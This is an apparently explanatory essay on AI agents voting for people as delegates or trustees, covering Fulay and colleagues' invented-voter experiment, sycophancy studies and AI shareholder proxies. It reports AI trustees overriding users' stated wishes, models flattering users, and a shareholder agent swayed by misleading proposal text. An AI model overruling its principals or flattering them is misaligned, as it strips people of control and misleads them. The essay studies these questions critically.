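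The improved agreement with experts is also hard to interpret. On those five subjects, the models' defaults already matched the experts' views, except that Claude Sonnet opposed both banning genetically modified food and allowing it. A trustee that drifted towards its default would therefore agree with the experts more, even if its judgement hadn't improved. To distinguish good judgement from drift, researchers would need more policies on which a model's default disagrees with the experts.

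Experts on tariffs mostly agree about what is good for a country, which may not be good for everyone in it. As a trustee, Claude Sonnet opposed higher tariffs in 99% of its votes. Yet 17 of the 100 invented people worked in production, transport and similar jobs, and a tariff would probably benefit at least a few of them.

GPT-4o mini did worse. As a trustee, it voted to increase tariffs 97% of the time and to keep them low 100% of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model isn't capable enough to produce sound scores. Across the contested policies, its trustee votes matched its default 94% of the time on one set of wordings and 51% on the opposite set, compared with 74% and 70% for Claude Sonnet. We can therefore learn little from GPT-4o mini's average of 73% in the table, because it often voted for both a policy and its opposite. All four models are now old, and newer ones may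 well be more consistent, but a model could vote consistently as a trustee and still be wrong about what is good for Ruth.

### Why invented voters can't show that anyone benefited

GPT-4o made up the people, and the models made up the effects of each policy on them. Because Margaret isn't real, nobody can observe how a pension affects her and check whether 85 was a better estimate than 50. The experiment shows how models' votes change when researchers ask about a person's welfare instead of that person's likely vote. It can't show that the trustee votes served anyone's interests, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge.

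The delegate votes have a similar weakness. A delegate does what people say they want, but Margaret never said anything about pensions. GPT-4o inferred her opposition from her party, her background in business and her general beliefs. A real Republican in her position might support the pension. The experiment therefore compares a guess about each person's opinions with a guess about their welfare, and the trustee votes might sometimes be closer to what real people say.

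Researchers could test the delegate votes fairly easily by asking real people how they would vote. The trustee votes would be much harder to test, because that would take long-term evidence about households of the kind missing from the dispute over the Bush tax cut. Saward (2006) objects in *The Representative Claim* that the dispute over delegates and trustees assumes people have fixed interests that a representative can know. A score out of 100 makes that assumption easy to overlook. As a more practical test, Fulay and colleagues suggest explaining the trade-offs to people and asking whether they endorse the trustee's reasoning.

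### Flattery and the gap between approval and interest

Since welfare is hard to measure, a developer might let users decide by rating their agents. But people often give high ratings to answers that tell them they are right. When a model agrees with, flatters or validates its users excessively, researchers call this *sycophancy*.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had voted that they were. On average, the eleven models tested told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to endorse what they had done, or one that did not. On a seven-point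 scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to the other. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 people, in which even one sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. This is strong evidence that flattery changes what people think of their own conduct. It is less direct evidence that flattery harms them, because the experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, not how the friendships or marriages turned out. Some of those people may also have had nothing to apologise for.

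*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests what people like about these answers. In the study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to describe theirs as objective. So at least some users seem to know that they are choosing comfort over advice, which may sometimes be reasonable.

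But people don't like every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people respond well to a chatbot's excitement but not to its obsequiousness. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after realising that ChatGPT had been flattering them. They would presumably have rated ChatGPT very differently before and after they realised this.

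The evidence that training on people's ratings teaches models to flatter is weaker than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about models' answers. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

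Fulay and colleagues connect sycophancy with delegates because both put what a person wants now ahead of that person's longer-term interests. The comparison is misleading in one respect, since a flatterer speaks to Ruth and a delegate speaks to other people on her behalf. Her agent could tell her that it thinks tariffs will cost her money, listen to her answer, and then argue for tariffs as well as it can. Burke ended the speech at Bristol by telling voters they did not wish for a flatterer. That is a good reason for a representative to be honest with voters, but it isn't by itself a reason to vote against their wishes.

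### The defence of following what people say

*Paternalism* means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Warning Ruth about prices isn't paternalism, because she still decides, but it would be paternalistic to argue for lower tariffs in her name after she has heard the warning and rejected it. The objection from autonomy is that the decision belongs to her, so overriding it wrongs her even if she ends up with more money.

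Anthis and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that people care about more than having their views reported correctly. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but most still preferred to speak for themselves. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion" despite the interview. A delegate that only repeats Ruth's views would not fully resolve this complaint, but a trustee that replaces them would presumably make it worse.

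Another advantage of delegates is that people can check them. If Ruth asks for higher tariffs and her delegate argues for lower ones, she can see that it didn't do as she asked. If her agent is a trustee, the same disagreement might mean that it made a mistake or that it saw something she missed.

Suppose Ruth has 100 votes to cast, each with two options, one of which is better for her. Her stated wishes pick the better option 70% of the time, a model acting as her trustee picks it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The trustee will be right when she is wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of votes, and wrong when she is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. It therefore overrules her 38 times, and 14 of those decisions (37%) make her worse off. She still gets 80 good votes instead of 70, but she can't tell the 24 good decisions from the 14 bad ones, and she has only the developer's claim that the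 trustee is right 80% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, it will overrule her 46 times and be wrong in 28 of them.

Delegates also give less power to the companies that develop the models. Burke was one of several hundred members of Parliament with different opinions, but if millions of people used the same model as a trustee, its views on immigration or pensions would influence all of their votes at once. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustees could concentrate power in the companies that provide them, and their results suggest that Republicans would lose most. Individual voters make mistakes too, but their mistakes partly cancel out unless they share the same misinformation.

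This argument for delegates seems to me weaker in practice than in principle, because a developer's values can also influence the questions an agent asks or the guesses it makes when it has no instructions. Still, Ruth can correct a wrong record of her opinion much more easily than she can correct a model's idea of a good life.

The case for delegates is strongest when someone's wish is informed, concerns what kind of society they want, and will affect a public decision, and weakest when the wish rests on a plain factual mistake. If Ruth has overlooked her firm's plywood, for example, the obvious remedy is to ask her about it. Overruling her without asking would be hard to justify unless she had already told the agent what to do in such cases.

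### Designs in between

Pitkin described several positions between pure delegate and pure trustee. One representative might use discretion on routine matters but consult people before doing anything new or controversial. Another might do what people would probably want until they give instructions, and then obey. An AI agent can follow rules like these more easily than a member of Congress can, because it has one person to consult instead of several hundred thousand.

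*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday situations at home and at work. In written comments, participants tended to favour letting AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. But how much they wanted to automate depended heavily on the task, so they may not want the same arrangement for voting.

Company votes may be a good place to try these designs. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing what they want. Some large managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's trial. Another idea is to have about 150 randomly chosen investors discuss the issues and write guidelines. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* instead proposes giving each investor an AI proxy. The proxy would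 learn from the investor's answers and comments, estimate the probability that the investor would support each shareholder proposal, and pass that estimate to the fund.

The fund would weight each estimate by the size of the investment. Suppose three people have invested $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, and their proxies put their chances of supporting a proposal at 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. Estimated support is

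0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.59.

If the fund rounds each estimate to yes or no before adding them up, support falls to 50%, because the largest investor now counts as entirely opposed. So even when a proxy only predicts people's wishes, the fund must still make choices that can decide a close vote.

The proposal also suggests that proxies might eventually predict how investors *would* vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each question. Such a proxy would fall between a delegate and a trustee. It would keep the investor's aims, such as protecting the climate without harming the industry they work in, but use better information about how to achieve them. Unlike the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, it would predict a person's considered opinion rather than score their welfare.

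Researchers can check an ordinary prediction against an investor's actual vote. A prediction of how the investor would vote if informed is harder to check because most investors never become informed, so researchers would have to pay some of them to study the proposals first. Without such a test, nobody could tell whether a proxy's vote reflected the investor's informed view or only the proxy's default.

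*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* recommends that proxies report their votes with reasons and let investors correct them. It also suggests research on showing people a prediction of how they would vote if they were informed. Offering the prediction as advice would remove most of the paternalism. The paper is less convincing when it calls AI proxies "incorruptible", because misleading text in a proposal easily swayed the political scientist's shareholder agent.

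Shareholder votes are also an easier case than elections. Investors who don't vote have already left the decision to a fund manager, so a proxy that makes a few mistakes may still give them more say than they have now. Voting power in a company depends on money, and an investor who dislikes the result can sell, while Ruth has no similar way out of US trade policy.

For a decision like the tariff consultation, a cautious agent could compare what Ruth has said with what it predicts she would say if she were informed, act when the two agree, and ask her when they don't. This would burden some people more than others. In Fulay and colleagues' results on contested policies, the share of Republicans' votes matching the model's default differed by 43 percentage points between delegate and trustee, so the two must have voted differently at least 43% of the time. For Democrats, the minimum is 6%.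 If predictions of informed opinion shifted in the same way, agents would question Republicans far more often than Democrats, and each question would be another chance to change their minds. Ruth could limit this by setting rules in advance. For example, she might let the agent use its own judgement about which parts and materials to exempt, but not about whether tariffs on finished cabinets should go up.
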